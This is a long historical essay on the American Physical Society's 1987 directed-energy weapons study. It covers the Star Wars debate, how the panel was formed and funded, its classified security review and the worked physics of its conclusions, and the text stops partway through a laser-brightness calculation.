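# Professional society reviews of contested weapons: the American Physical Society's 1987 study of directed-energy weapons and what it implies for frontier AI

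## What was the dispute over beam weapons, and why did a physics society step in?

In April 1987 the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional society of physicists in the United States, published a 424-page unclassified study of directed-energy weapons. These weapons damage their targets with lasers or particle beams. President Ronald Reagan's government hoped they might one day destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, and was funding research on them under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars". Physicists disagreed, often angrily, about whether the idea could work. The APS set out to establish how far the technology had advanced and how much more progress it needed.

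### The speech and the programme

Reagan announced the idea in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. About four-fifths of the speech concerned rearmament, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). The United States had long relied on deterrence, the promise to retaliate against any nuclear attack. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) granted that deterrence had worked for more than three decades, but he asked scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete".

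The proposal had no technical study behind it, as the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell complained in *Thoughts of a retiring APS president* (1987). He quoted a letter from John Bardeen, who sat on the White House Science Council in 1983. The council met only days before the speech and already had a panel looking at some of the technology, but according to Bardeen, nobody consulted the council.

The studies came afterwards, and the Pentagon described them in its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985, Reagan Library). One team, under James Fletcher, concluded that new technologies justified a major research effort to establish feasibility, but not yet to build anything. A parallel team looked at strategy. SDI began in January 1984 on the Fletcher team's plan, and a new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran it. For the first year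 the Pentagon asked for $1,777 million and Congress gave it $1,400 million. A later president and Congress were to decide in the early 1990s whether to develop a working defence.

People disagreed about what the defence was supposed to achieve. The Pentagon's goals included eliminating the threat from ballistic missiles, but also the much more modest aim of providing a better basis for deterrence. By 1986 Simon Worden, an SDIO official, was complaining of a "misconception" among physicists that the programme sought a perfect defence. Shielding every American city is a very different engineering problem from partially screening missile silos, and people on opposite sides of the argument were often judging different problems.

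### Why the first minutes mattered

A long-range missile's flight has four phases. The physicist Ashton Carter wrote *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) for the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. He used the example of a hypothetical future Soviet missile with the engines of the American MX.

- **Boost:** three rocket stages burn in turn for about three minutes and lift the missile to some 200 km.
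- **Post-boost:** a small vehicle called the bus carries on with ten warheads. For about 500 seconds it adjusts its course, releases a warhead, adjusts again and releases the next, dropping decoys as it goes.
- **Midcourse:** warheads and decoys coast through space together, reaching about 1,200 km above the Earth.
- **Terminal:** everything meets the upper atmosphere at about 100 km, a little over two minutes before impact. The air slows the lighter decoys, which helps to give the warheads away.

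A missile is an attractive target during its boost phase. The booster is easier to damage than a warhead, its exhaust is hot enough for sensors in space to detect, and all the warheads are still aboard. A decoy booster would have to give off just as much heat. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 of these missiles, but Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis estimated in the 1987 study, *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, that by midcourse there could be half a million objects or more, including decoys. Even if a boost-phase defence stopped 80% of the boosters, 100,000 objects or more would still reach the later layers.

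The defence has three minutes to act, or five against the older liquid-fuelled Soviet SS-18, and it has to strike from space over enemy territory. Kinetic-energy weapons, which are interceptor rockets that destroy a missile by colliding with it, could not arrive in time from the ground. Drell estimated that the United States would need tens of thousands of them in orbit to counter the existing Soviet force. A laser beam crosses 3,000 km in a hundredth of a second. If it could deliver enough energy to a small spot at that range, and hold the spot steady on an accelerating rocket, a few minutes might be enough to destroy one missile after another.

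### Five ways to make a beam

SDI's researchers had five main candidates, and Bloembergen and colleagues explain how each one works.

A chemical laser gets its energy from a reaction between gases. In the best-known type, fluorine atoms react with hydrogen to form vibrating molecules, which release their extra energy as infrared light. The compact power source suits a satellite, but the long wavelength requires large mirrors, and the atmosphere absorbs much of this laser's light.

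The excimer laser produces ultraviolet light from molecules, such as krypton fluoride, that hold together firmly only while they are in an excited state. An electron beam or an electrical discharge creates these molecules in a gas, and they give off light as they drop out of that state. A free-electron laser uses electrons instead of a gas. An accelerator fires them through a magnetic field that undulates along their path, which makes them swing from side to side and radiate in step. Designers mostly meant to keep both kinds of laser on the ground and bounce their light off mirrors in orbit.

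The X-ray laser was the strangest of the five because it draws its power from a nuclear explosion. It packs so much energy into so little weight that a rocket could in principle carry it into space at the last moment. SDI focused mainly on non-nuclear weapons, but the Reagan Library report justified research on nuclear-driven ones as a way to understand them and a hedge against Soviet work.

Particle beams come from accelerators like those physicists use in research. The Earth's magnetic field bends a beam of charged particles, so the favoured design accelerates hydrogen ions that carry an extra electron and then strips that electron off, leaving neutral atoms that fly straight. These atoms deposit their energy inside the target, whereas a laser heats only the surface. An electron beam stays charged, so it would need a laser to make a channel of ionised gas for it to follow.

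The atmosphere limits several of these weapons. X-rays cannot reach targets below about 80 km, and a neutral particle beam breaks up below about 120 km. Carter reported studies for the Pentagon in which a missile carrying a quarter less payload could finish its boost in under a minute, at 80 to 90 km. The X-ray laser would have almost no time to fire at such a missile during its boost, and the particle beam would have no time at all.

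### Physicists take sides

Opposition was most visible on campuses. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge to refuse SDI money, and by May 1986 about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed it, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. John Kogut, one of the organisers, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that the signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The main reason for the boycott, he explained in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, was that space weapons would make nuclear war more likely while offering "only imaginary protection" from it. Each side's weapons would both threaten and invite a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, added in a newspaper advertisement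 that the plan was ruinously expensive and needed a wild coincidence of miracles for all its parts to work together.

Supporters seldom argued for a perfect shield. Solomon Buchsbaum of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who chaired the White House Science Council, told a Senate subcommittee that a defence could be reliable without being flawless, much as the telephone network is more reliable than its components. Physics Today's *Some physicists speak out in favor of Star Wars research* carries his testimony alongside a statement whose signers included the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner. The signers considered defence morally better than a standoff between offensive forces, and thought it would help against accidental launches and new nuclear states. Others objected mainly that the opposition was too hasty. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, refused to sign the Union of Concerned Scientists'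 position paper. He said in Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* that "the only defensible position for a scientist is to await the data."

The dispute was partly between the weapons laboratories and the universities, but a physicist's employer was not a reliable guide to his or her opinion of SDI. Los Alamos and Livermore were developing rival free-electron lasers for the programme, and the boycott was a campus movement. An employer probably did affect what a physicist was willing to sign, however. Laboratory employees had little control over where their funding came from, and for some of them signing the boycott might have amounted to a promise to resign, so it is poor evidence of what they thought. When critics circulated a letter that asked only for limits on SDI, its sponsors included J. Carson Mark, a veteran of Los Alamos, and Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories.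 The committee that formed to support SDI had Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University as its acting chairman and Martin Hoffert of New York University as its spokesman. At Cornell itself, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members had shown some interest in SDI contracts, as Physics Today reported in November 1985.

The best measure of physicists' opinion is a telephone survey of 549 APS members, chosen at random from the society's directory by the firm Hart Research. The Union of Concerned Scientists paid for the survey, which is a reason for some caution, but the random sample makes it far better evidence than a petition. Respondents called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deployment by 62% to 23%. They were almost evenly split on testing (49% against, 43% for) and supported basic laboratory research by 77% to 21%.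 Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew the most about the subject.

A Cornell survey of National Academy of Sciences members in the physical sciences, mathematics and engineering produced a more lopsided result. Of the 74% who responded, 78% rated the prospects of an effective and survivable defence within 25 years as poor or extremely poor. Physics Today reported in January 1987 that Seitz dismissed the result because most of the respondents had probably never worked on the programme. One of the physicists behind the survey replied that people commonly ask distinguished scientists about work they are not involved in. That is true, but Seitz had a point, because a poll of scientists' opinions doesn't show how powerful a laser is or how powerful it would need to be.

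### What a society could add

A professional society admits people because they work in a field, whatever their employer or politics. The APS was founded in 1899 and exists to advance and spread the knowledge of physics. The American Institute of Physics' *Finding Aid to the Records of the American Physical Society* describes the members as educators, industrial and government researchers, and students. The society had about 37,000 members in 1986. When such a society reviews a technical question, it appoints a panel from the field, sets the terms, has other experts check the draft and publishes the result under its own name.

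Other bodies could assess SDI, but each had a drawback. A government advisory panel answers to the officials who appoint it, and they can keep its advice to themselves. Congress had its own analysts in the Office of Technology Assessment. Carter's paper for that office, written with full access to classified material, was highly critical of missile defence in space, and the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* charged that politics might be influencing the office. The National Academy of Sciences elects its members for distinction and does much of its advisory work at the government's request. The Union of Concerned Scientists assembled a technical panel, which judged Reagan's shield unattainable, but Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* called the verdict "unsurprising", given the group's known views. A society with members on both sides of the dispute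 was more likely to be heard by both.

The APS Council, the society's elected governing body, authorised the study in November 1983. SDI did not yet formally exist and the big petitions were still to come, so the Council was responding to the first arguments over the speech rather than to the dispute of 1985 and 1986. It wanted an unclassified technical report that would inform public debate. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, welcomed the plan but hoped for something the Council had not promised. In a letter quoted in Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, he wrote that an impartial study could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims".

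Staying neutral was not easy for the APS while its members were signing petitions. Jay Orear of Cornell prepared a motion on SDI for the Council's meeting in January 1986, but the Council instead set up a committee to consider whether it should make any statement (Orear and Havens 1986). That April the society's director of public affairs told an APS meeting that SDI was bad for the economy. SDIO officials stayed away from the session, which to Worden "looked like an occasion to beat up on SDI". Drell kept his views on SDI out of society meetings and publications while he held office, but the APS could not assume that the programme's managers would see it as impartial.

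The society had experience with technical reviews. In 1975 a federally funded group of twelve had spent a year studying the safety of the standard type of American nuclear power plant. Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety* reports that the group kept to technical questions, left out matters such as waste disposal, and reported to the Council through a separate committee of three eminent physicists. The group found no grounds for substantial short-term concern. It also found that nobody could yet calculate the risks properly, and that a major accident would probably harm more people than earlier estimates had suggested. Some 50 to 60 members of Congress and their staff came to a briefing, according to Physics Today's *Reactor study captures interest in diverse sectors*, and Senator Henry Jackson asked the responsible agencies to respond to the recommendations.

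The second study, requested by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published in February 1985, examined the radioactive material that a severe reactor accident might release. As Levi reported in *Radionuclide releases from severe accidents at nuclear power plants*, the APS group agreed that many accidents would release much less than people had thought, but refused to extend that conclusion to every accident at every plant. An American Nuclear Society committee reviewed many of the same questions and was noticeably more confident that the old estimates were too high. A professional society's review therefore does not settle a question, and its conclusions can depend on which society conducts it.

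These studies left the APS with a working method and some experienced people. Charles Hebel of Xerox, a member of the 1975 group, became executive officer of the beam-weapons study. Other veterans had taken sides on SDI. Richard Garwin, from the 1975 group, spoke for the Union of Concerned Scientists, while Peter Auer, from the 1985 group, signed the same statement as Wigner. Neither reactor study had depended on military secrets, but many of the facts about beam weapons were classified, and the Council would need the Pentagon's help to get them.

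## How was an independent report written from classified information?

The APS asked for that help almost at once. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Council authorised the study on 20 November 1983 and hoped that the authors would be able to see classified material. DeLauer wrote his encouraging letter three weeks later, on 12 December, to Charles Hebel, then vice-chairman of the society's Panel on Public Affairs. The society took another year to form the study group that would write the report, and the group first met in February 1985. The Council had originally imagined an unclassified report by the autumn of 1985. At its first meeting the group was aiming for April 1986, as Physics Today reported, but the report came out on 23 April 1987.

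Accounts of the study's length differ because they use different start and end dates. The society called it an 18-month study in a press release, which appears in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). That is roughly the time from the first meeting to September 1986, when the panel submitted its text for security review. Kumar Patel, one of the two chairmen, told physicists at the society's spring meeting that the study had taken 21 months from start to release. That would put the start in July 1985, just after the government had promised its cooperation, so Patel may have left out the months before the panel could do classified work. Twenty-six months passed between the first meeting and publication, and 41 between the Council's vote and publication. The 41-month figure matters most if a review is meant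 to reach people before they make a decision.

### A narrow charter

The society described its plan in a grant proposal, excerpted alongside the summary by Bloembergen and colleagues. The panel was to examine how physicists generate intense laser and particle beams, why the beams spread or become unstable, how they travel over thousands of kilometres and what they do to the material they hit. It was also to judge whether full-scale components, from power supplies to aiming systems, were feasible, looking about a decade ahead. It would identify the limits set by the laws of physics and the open physical questions. It would test components against representative targets but would not evaluate any particular defence system in detail.

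The proposal excluded one topic on grounds of secrecy. The panel would consider what X-ray lasers could do, but not how a small nuclear explosion powers one, because that was "an inherently classified subject". In practice the panel went slightly further, and a subcommittee reviewed the progress of X-ray laser research. X-ray lasers had the most public mystique of the weapons in the study but got some of the thinnest treatment, with a main section of about two pages, compared with twelve on chemical lasers.

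The panel also dropped other subjects. The society had promised to compare beams with some kinetic-energy (projectile) weapons, give order-of-magnitude cost estimates and note where treaties might restrict field tests. The finished report discusses kinetic-energy weapons only where they might support a beam weapon, and it leaves out cost, arms control, strategic stability and the demand for skilled engineers. It mentions the problems of command and control, including the software that would run a battle, but does not analyse them in detail.

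George Pake of Xerox, who chaired the committee that checked the report, gave some of the reasons in his letter of 20 April 1987 to the Council. Nobody knew enough about the future hardware to estimate its cost accurately, and the panel did not think it could improve much on existing estimates with the time and money it had. With classified access, the panel could learn what a particular laser had achieved. Even so, it could not judge how well SDIO was running its research, because the programme was too broad and too much of it was secret.

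The society also had a more general reason to keep the charter narrow. Any competent physicist can check a calculation of how far a beam spreads, but physicists have no special authority on arms control, and a reader who dislikes a panel's opinion on arms control may stop trusting its calculations too. Richard Wilson of Harvard, who had led the 1985 reactor study, described his own restraint in a letter printed with one from the beam-weapons panel, Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues (1987), in *The APS Council and the DEW study*. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked him four times whether to change the rules on emergency planning. Each time Wilson answered that his group had not considered the matter in detail, and he kept his personal views on nuclear power to himself for another six months. He believed, reasonably, that this restraint was why people read the reactor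 report so widely.

Because of its narrow charter, the panel could discuss only in general terms the problems of scaling up the parts and joining them into a working whole, which Pake conceded "could well be the most important" for a defence's effectiveness. At the press conference Patel explained that the panel had not said whether a defence would work because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means." While the panel worked, SDIO shifted its short-term plans towards kinetic-energy weapons and left beams mostly with the job of telling warheads from decoys, so the report gave its fullest attention to weapons that SDIO no longer expected to use first. The Wall Street Journal's editorial writers complained that the report "had nothing to do with near-term prospects", according to Physics Today's *APS Star Wars study given prominent coverage in US press*. They were right about the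 scope, although the charter was more than three years old by then and the society could hardly have foreseen SDIO's shift.

### Who sat on the panel

Both chairmen were laser physicists. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard had shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physics for helping to develop laser spectroscopy, which uses lasers to study matter, and Patel had invented the carbon dioxide laser. The front of the report lists the members and their employers.

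| Type of employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities | Nicolaas Bloembergen (Harvard), Abraham Hertzberg (Washington), Thomas Marshall (Columbia), Edwin Salpeter (Cornell), Jeremiah Sullivan (Illinois), James Wyant (Arizona), Amnon Yariv (Caltech), Richard Zare (Stanford) |
| Military and weapons laboratories | Petras Avizonis (Air Force Weapons Laboratory), Robert Clem and Bruce Miller (Sandia National Laboratories), Walter Morrow (MIT Lincoln Laboratory) |
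| Other government-funded institutions | Thomas Johnson (US Military Academy), Andrew Sessler (Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory) |
| Industry | Kumar Patel (AT&T Bell Laboratories) |
| Supporting roles | Charles Hebel (Xerox), executive officer; Alex Glass (KMS Fusion), principal consultant |

That makes fifteen members and two people in supporting roles, Hebel and Glass. Newspapers gave different totals. The New Zealand Press's *'Star wars' obstacles thought daunting* (1987) has fifteen, which excludes both Hebel and Glass, while the Wall Street Journal counted seventeen, which includes them. The Albuquerque Tribune's sixteen may include Glass but not Hebel, since Glass later signed a letter as a member of the study group and Hebel did not. Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, repeatedly gave eighteen, but no printed list has that many names. The Boston Globe counted five scientists from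 four weapons laboratories, but the list has four from three. The Globe's fifth was probably either Sessler, whose laboratory at Berkeley mainly did open research, or Michael May of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who was on the review committee.

The historian Benjamin Wilson points out in *Light and Shadow* that most members of the panel worked or consulted for organisations that SDI funded, although the APS wanted a completely objective and independent analysis. Some of the ties were decades old. In the early 1960s Bloembergen and Charles Townes, who later sat on the review committee, studied whether lasers could shoot down ballistic missiles as consultants to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. The APS was asking Bloembergen to judge an idea that had helped to make his career, since that work helped to launch nonlinear optics, the study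 of how very intense light interacts with matter, and his Nobel Prize came out of it.

Other people suspected the panel of the opposite bias. In May 1987 Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist, told Republican members of Congress that some of the panel and review committee opposed SDI or had "expressed deep reservations in private" about it. Wood relied on a technical critique by Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, but Canavan rejected the charge of bias. "The fault is not in the panel's politics but in its math," he told Physics Today (1987). Salpeter and Sullivan's affiliations could also have raised suspicion, because they came from Cornell and Illinois, where the boycott of SDI money began, but this is weak evidence of what either man thought.

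Despite their ties to SDI, the panel's members don't seem to have written the report to please the people who funded their laboratories, since they concluded that every candidate weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold. A subtler bias is harder to rule out, because people who do research on lasers benefit when an authoritative report calls for more of it. The panel's best-known finding was that a decade or more of intensive research had to come before any informed decision, and Val Fitch, the society's president in 1987, praised the report for indirectly showing where research money would be most effective. But the members' contracts aren't needed to explain that call for research, which was close to the profession's ordinary view. Most APS members already supported basic laboratory research on SDI.

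The ties also brought in knowledge that the panel could not easily have got elsewhere. Avizonis, who worked on the chapter about beam control, was technical director of the lasers and optics division at the Air Force laboratory. A panel without such people would have looked more independent, but it would have had to learn the state of the art from SDIO's briefers, with no member who could tell when a briefer was being optimistic. That seems a worse dependence than the one the society accepted. SDIO objected strongly to the report's conclusions but described its technical chapters as an "objective independent appraisal". The society could have disclosed more, though. The list at the front of the report gives employers but not consulting work, so readers could not have learned from it most of what Benjamin Wilson describes.

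The panel's unanimity carried more weight because its members had different kinds of employers. Richard Wilson called the study a consensus report, and a conclusion shared by physicists from Sandia, the Air Force, Columbia and Stanford is difficult to dismiss as the politics of university physicists. Fourteen of the seventeen members also signed the open letter objecting that the Council had joined its own statement on SDI to a summary of their findings, so they were prepared to defend the study's scope against the society as well as the Pentagon.

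People who agree on a text can still read it differently. In the autumn of 1986 Marshall said that much of SDI "could benefit by staying in the lab for 10 years". After publication, Avizonis told the Albuquerque Tribune that "there was no basic science that said you cannot do it". He also called it a huge overgeneralisation to say the technology would take ten years to finish, and said the panel had not examined timing item by item in great detail. He was not directly contradicting the report, whose decade referred to the research needed before a decision. But his remarks suggest that the members agreed more firmly about the size of the technical gaps than about how long it would take to close them.

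### The committee that checked the panel

As in the 1975 reactor study, a separate review committee advised the Council on whether to accept the panel's work. Its six members were Pake, May, Townes, Wolfgang Panofsky of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, the laser physicist Arthur Schawlow of Stanford, and Herbert York of the University of California, who had been Livermore's first director. Together they had first-hand experience of lasers, accelerators and weapons laboratories. When the panel produced a draft in June 1986, the committee told the panel to write something closer to a finished report before sending anything to the government.

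The two groups were separate, but some of their members had professional ties. Schawlow had shared the 1981 Nobel Prize with Bloembergen. Hebel worked for Xerox, where Pake was vice-president for research when the committee formed. The panel cited a private communication from Townes as its source for the size of the largest telescope mirrors. These ties were not improper, and it would have been hard to find six experts of this standing who did not know the panel. But they made the committee weaker protection against assumptions that the whole field shared than against technical mistakes, which it was well placed to catch.

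### Money and access

The APS took no federal money for the study, although George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, had offered to try to arrange support from government agencies. The Carnegie Corporation and the John D. and Catherine MacArthur Foundation each gave $200,000, and the APS paid the rest. This was a sensible change from the 1975 reactor study, which was federally funded. The government already held the secrets and would decide which of them the panel could publish, and paying for the study could have given it more influence.

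Private funding covered the study's budget, but not all of its costs. The Wall Street Journal scoffed at "17 physicists with other full-time jobs" second-guessing an SDI effort of 2,000 people. But the members gave much of their time to the study, and their employers, several of them federal or federally funded, presumably kept paying their salaries. Government agencies, national laboratories and contractors also gave the panel extensive help. The statement that there was no federal support is accurate about grants but would be misleading about who bore the cost.

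By June 1985 Keyworth and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of SDIO, had assured the panel that they would cooperate. Its members received classified technical briefings and in exchange agreed to let the government review the report before publication. Cohen, in *Classified SDI Report Revised for Publication*, described the panel as the first group of independent scientists to see the Pentagon's confidential documents on SDI. Carter had already used classified material for his 1984 paper, but he was a single author working for Congress. Giving such access to a professional society that would publish under its own name was new.

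The panel needed real performance figures and the right to say that it had seen them. SDIO wanted to keep its secrets, and it could hope that a respectable society would take the programme seriously. But the government had more power in the arrangement. The Harvard Crimson's *Suspicious Secrecy* (1986) described the review as a check for classified data, which should not affect the panel's opinions. However, the government also decided what counted as classified, and the published accounts mention no outside referee. If the two sides disagreed, the panel's main recourse was to refuse to publish.

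A panel that gets its information through briefings also partly adopts its host's view of which designs deserve attention. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), the study's two chairmen defended some of the report's disputed assumptions by pointing to what they had been shown. They had assumed that orbiting lasers would fire over about 2,000 km because most of the presentations did. They had not analysed a system of many small lasers on the ground because nobody had presented a detailed version of one. These are respectable answers, particularly since SDIO's own planners had rejected the small lasers.

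### From half the report to a few deletions

On 25 September 1986 the panel sent Abrahamson more than 800 double-spaced pages, with over 100 figures and tables, and believed all of it was unclassified. By mid-November their disagreement over classification was public. Bloembergen said diplomatically that there were "certain questions on items" that SDIO wanted to classify. In December SDIO told the panel that it considered roughly half the report classified.

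That is an enormous gap between two groups who both knew the material. Shortly before Christmas the panel met SDIO officials and went through the report paragraph by paragraph. Members then took sections away to rewrite, in many cases replacing the offending material with their own calculations or references to the open literature. This suggests that many of the objections concerned where a fact came from or how precisely the panel stated it, rather than the underlying physics. A figure from a secret briefing may be unpublishable, but a physicist can sometimes calculate a similar one from textbook values or cite a published source.

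The published summary shows some traces of this method. For the X-ray laser, the most secret of the weapons, the panel cited a calculation in Nature, a Livermore official's remarks in Science and a magazine article from November 1986. The panel had submitted its text in September, so it must have added the magazine article afterwards. Rewriting of this kind helps readers, because they can look up an open source or repeat a calculation, which they couldn't do with a briefing. But the open source may be less accurate or less recent than what the author knows.

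The panel returned its revised text on 15 January 1987. "The document remains the same, it was just cleaned up," Marshall told Cohen, and Patel said that they had won on every problem to their satisfaction. Patel expected publication within a few weeks, and at the end of January Louis Marquet of SDIO told a physics meeting in San Francisco that the report was about to appear.

They were both too hopeful. Lawyers and classification officials at SDIO read the report, as did the State Department, the Department of Energy and the three military services, which took at least a month. It also went to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, including the Pentagon's public information staff. On 21 March SDIO sent Patel a version with passages removed. The panel and the review committee rejected it because they thought the missing passages were crucial to the report's integrity.

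Members had said in November that they would be unwilling to publish without the disputed sections. That threat now had some force because the Pentagon had endorsed the study in writing, SDIO had announced that it was coming, and newspapers were following the story. If the panel had refused to publish, the government would have had to explain why the country's physicists could not publish a report it had encouraged them to write. Patel negotiated with SDIO and the Secretary's office, which restored some of the material. On 10 April he agreed to a few last changes and deletions, and SDIO's directed-energy office gave the go-ahead.

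After a wait of more than six months, the remaining steps took two weeks. The American Institute of Physics rushed to typeset and print the report while Pake's committee and the Council read photocopies. Pake sent his approval on 20 April, the Council adopted the report the next day, and the society released it on 23 April. The long review and the hurried finish left at least one inconsistency in the text. The chairmen complained that SDIO's classification requirements had changed during the review. SDIO first altered the figure for the power of the best chemical laser, then later allowed it back, and the summary ended up with a different figure from the chapter it was based on.

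### Politics or paperwork?

Some panel members believed that the final delay was political. Yoo's *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, published in the Harvard Crimson on 11 April 1987, quoted several of them anonymously. They said that the Pentagon's security experts had cleared the report, but that a week later the office of Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, judged parts of it "problematic and unpublishable". They thought Weinberger's staff wanted to withhold it while Congress was deciding on SDI's budget. A Crimson editorial had raised a similar suspicion in November, noting that the administration had already classified a report on SDI by the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative arm.

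An SDIO spokesman, Major David Rigby, denied that politics had anything to do with the delay but would not say who was reviewing the report. A member of the panel told Physics Today that the report's length had slowed it down: "After all, who wants to read an 800-page report?" By this member's account, some SDIO staff were the panel's allies and had to push the bureaucracy hard to get the report out. The anonymous members who blamed Weinberger partly agreed, saying that Abrahamson had written to the Secretary's office and strongly urged publication.

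Bureaucracy is enough to explain most of the delay. A report of that length, passing through at least seven offices with different secrets to protect, could easily take from January to March without anyone deliberately delaying it. This explanation is less convincing for the last few weeks. An office that found new objections after the security experts had finished was either more cautious than they were or worried about something besides security, and the involvement of public information staff makes the second possibility a little more likely. But if there was a plan to hide the report from Congress, it failed. The members were complaining to Yoo on 10 April, the same day that the go-ahead came, and in June both houses were still determined to cut SDI's request by $2 billion or more.

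Nobody outside the process could settle the question, because the evidence was the deleted text. In November, the Crimson's editorial writers argued that the government's reasons looked political, but admitted that they did not know what it wanted to remove. Security reviews always have this weakness, since the public cannot tell honest secrecy from political secrecy. It would have helped if the two sides had agreed in advance on a deadline and on a person with a security clearance, employed by neither side, to rule on disputed passages. The published accounts don't mention either arrangement.

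### What readers lost, and what Pake could promise them

Pake described the final cuts as "small but significant". He said that they affected a minuscule fraction of the text, and that the only important loss concerned countermeasures, the steps that the Soviet Union could take to defeat a defence. The panel could not discuss some of these in detail, but they were a very small share of those in the report. Pake's committee had seen an earlier draft, so it was well placed to judge the cuts. If the deletions biased the public version at all, they made it slightly more favourable to SDI, because they left out ways to defeat the weapons.

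An official can always tell outside critics of a secret programme that they would change their minds if they knew what the government knows. Seitz had dismissed the survey of National Academy members in much this way. Pake also addressed this objection for readers without clearances, writing that because the panel had seen classified information, its basic conclusions "will not be invalidated by any existing information not available to the public".

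Readers could not verify that promise directly and had to trust the people who made it. But breaking it would have been risky. SDIO's managers and the physicists at Livermore and Los Alamos knew the secret results, and some of them badly wanted to discredit the report. They could have declared that classified data overturned its basic conclusions without revealing the data. Readers also had fairly little to take on trust, because most of the report consisted of open calculations and references that other physicists could check. They needed Pake's word only that no secret breakthrough had made those calculations irrelevant. An assurance like this would be worth much less in a report that gave no reasoning.

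But it covered only the basic conclusions, not every number, and it could extend no further than the panel's own access. William Havens, the society's executive secretary, went too far when he advertised the study as resting on "full access to all the facts". A former Los Alamos physicist replied, in the same issue as the letter from Avizonis and colleagues, that he would gladly buy a copy but wanted a refund if the Soviets had not disclosed all their plans. He had a point, since the success of any defence depends on what the other side does, which no American briefing could settle. The panel also could not be certain that its hosts had shown it everything on the American side. Pake had already acknowledged that the programme was too secret and too broad for the panel to evaluate as a whole.

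The word "existing" also mattered, because the panel had done most of its work by the summer of 1986 and its information grew older during the security review. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization used this against the report in its public reply, calling it a snapshot of the time when the panel prepared it and saying that some technologies had since improved by several orders of magnitude. It gave a few examples publicly, offered a classified briefing with a fuller account of the progress and schedule, and printed a telephone number for readers with the clearance to attend.

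## What did the report conclude, and how did it calculate it?

The panel's main finding was that nobody yet knew enough to say whether beam weapons could defend the United States against missiles. In their summary, Bloembergen and colleagues found "insufficient information to decide whether the required extrapolations can or cannot be achieved", meaning the extrapolations from the laboratory performance of lasers and particle beams to the performance a defence would require. Most of the crucial components had to improve by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and in step with one another. "Even in the best of circumstances", physicists would need "a decade or more of intensive research" just to learn enough for an informed decision on whether the weapons could be effective and survive an attack. In the opening chapter, they added that a substantial deployment of beam weapons "cannot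 be foreseen before the year 2000".

The panel's decade was the time needed to reach a decision, and engineers would still have had to develop and build the weapons afterwards. The panel did not call the weapons impossible. A hurried reader could easily mistake the decade for a delivery date. The Scientist's *APS*, which reprinted parts of the report, had a headline that put Star Wars "a decade or more away".

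The decision on whether to develop a defence was due in the early 1990s. If the panel was right about how much was still unknown, the knowledge of beam weapons needed for that decision would not exist until 1997 at the earliest.

### Working backwards from the missile

The panel estimated how much energy would destroy a missile, then accounted for how a beam spreads and weakens over distance to calculate the output a weapon needs. It compared this requirement with the best laboratory result. According to a passage Physics Today quoted from the opening chapter, lethality, propagation and range together determine the brightness a weapon needs. Brightness is the power a beam sends into a unit of solid angle, a measure of how wide a cone is. A weapon can be bright because it is powerful or because its beam is narrow.

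A laser can destroy a missile in two ways. In a thermal kill, the beam stays on one spot for a second or so and burns through the skin or weakens it until the missile breaks up. In an impulse kill, a single enormous pulse turns a thin layer of the surface into hot gas so fast that the gas explodes outwards and sends a shock into the missile, which may tear the skin. Impulse kill is hard to protect a missile against, but physicists understood it less well than thermal kill.

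Nobody knew exactly how much heat a missile could take. In his 1984 paper for the Office of Technology Assessment, Carter judged that a carefully designed solid-fuelled missile could absorb up to about 10 kilojoules per square centimetre, but that the Soviet Union's existing large liquid-fuelled missiles might fail at 1 kilojoule or less. Yariv, who had served on the panel, wrote in *Star Wars Technology*, a 1988 article for Caltech's magazine, that the requirement was about 30 kilowatts per square centimetre for one second, or 30 kilojoules per square centimetre.

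These estimates differ by a factor of thirty, partly because they describe different missiles. Carter thought his figure for future missiles was reliable to within a factor of two or three, but that estimates for existing Soviet missiles could be off by a factor of ten. Because the inputs were so rough, it made sense for the panel to state most of its gaps in orders of magnitude. A twofold gap would have meant very little, but almost no correction to a missile's hardness would close a gap of 10,000.

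### One laser, worked through

Carter's example was a chemical laser in orbit with a power of 20 megawatts (MW), a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres and a mirror 10 metres across. The panel thought a chemical laser would need the same power.

Even a perfect mirror cannot send out a perfectly parallel beam, because light waves spread as they leave any opening. The angle of spread is roughly the wavelength divided by the mirror's diameter, or 0.27 millionths of a radian here. At a distance of 2,000 km, that makes a spot about half a metre wide. The greatest brightness the laser could have is

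brightness ≈ power × mirror area ÷ wavelength²

The mirror's area is 78.5 square metres and the square of the wavelength is 7.3 × 10⁻¹² square metres, so

brightness ≈ (2 × 10⁷ W × 78.5 m²) ÷ (7.3 × 10⁻¹² m²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ watts per steradian

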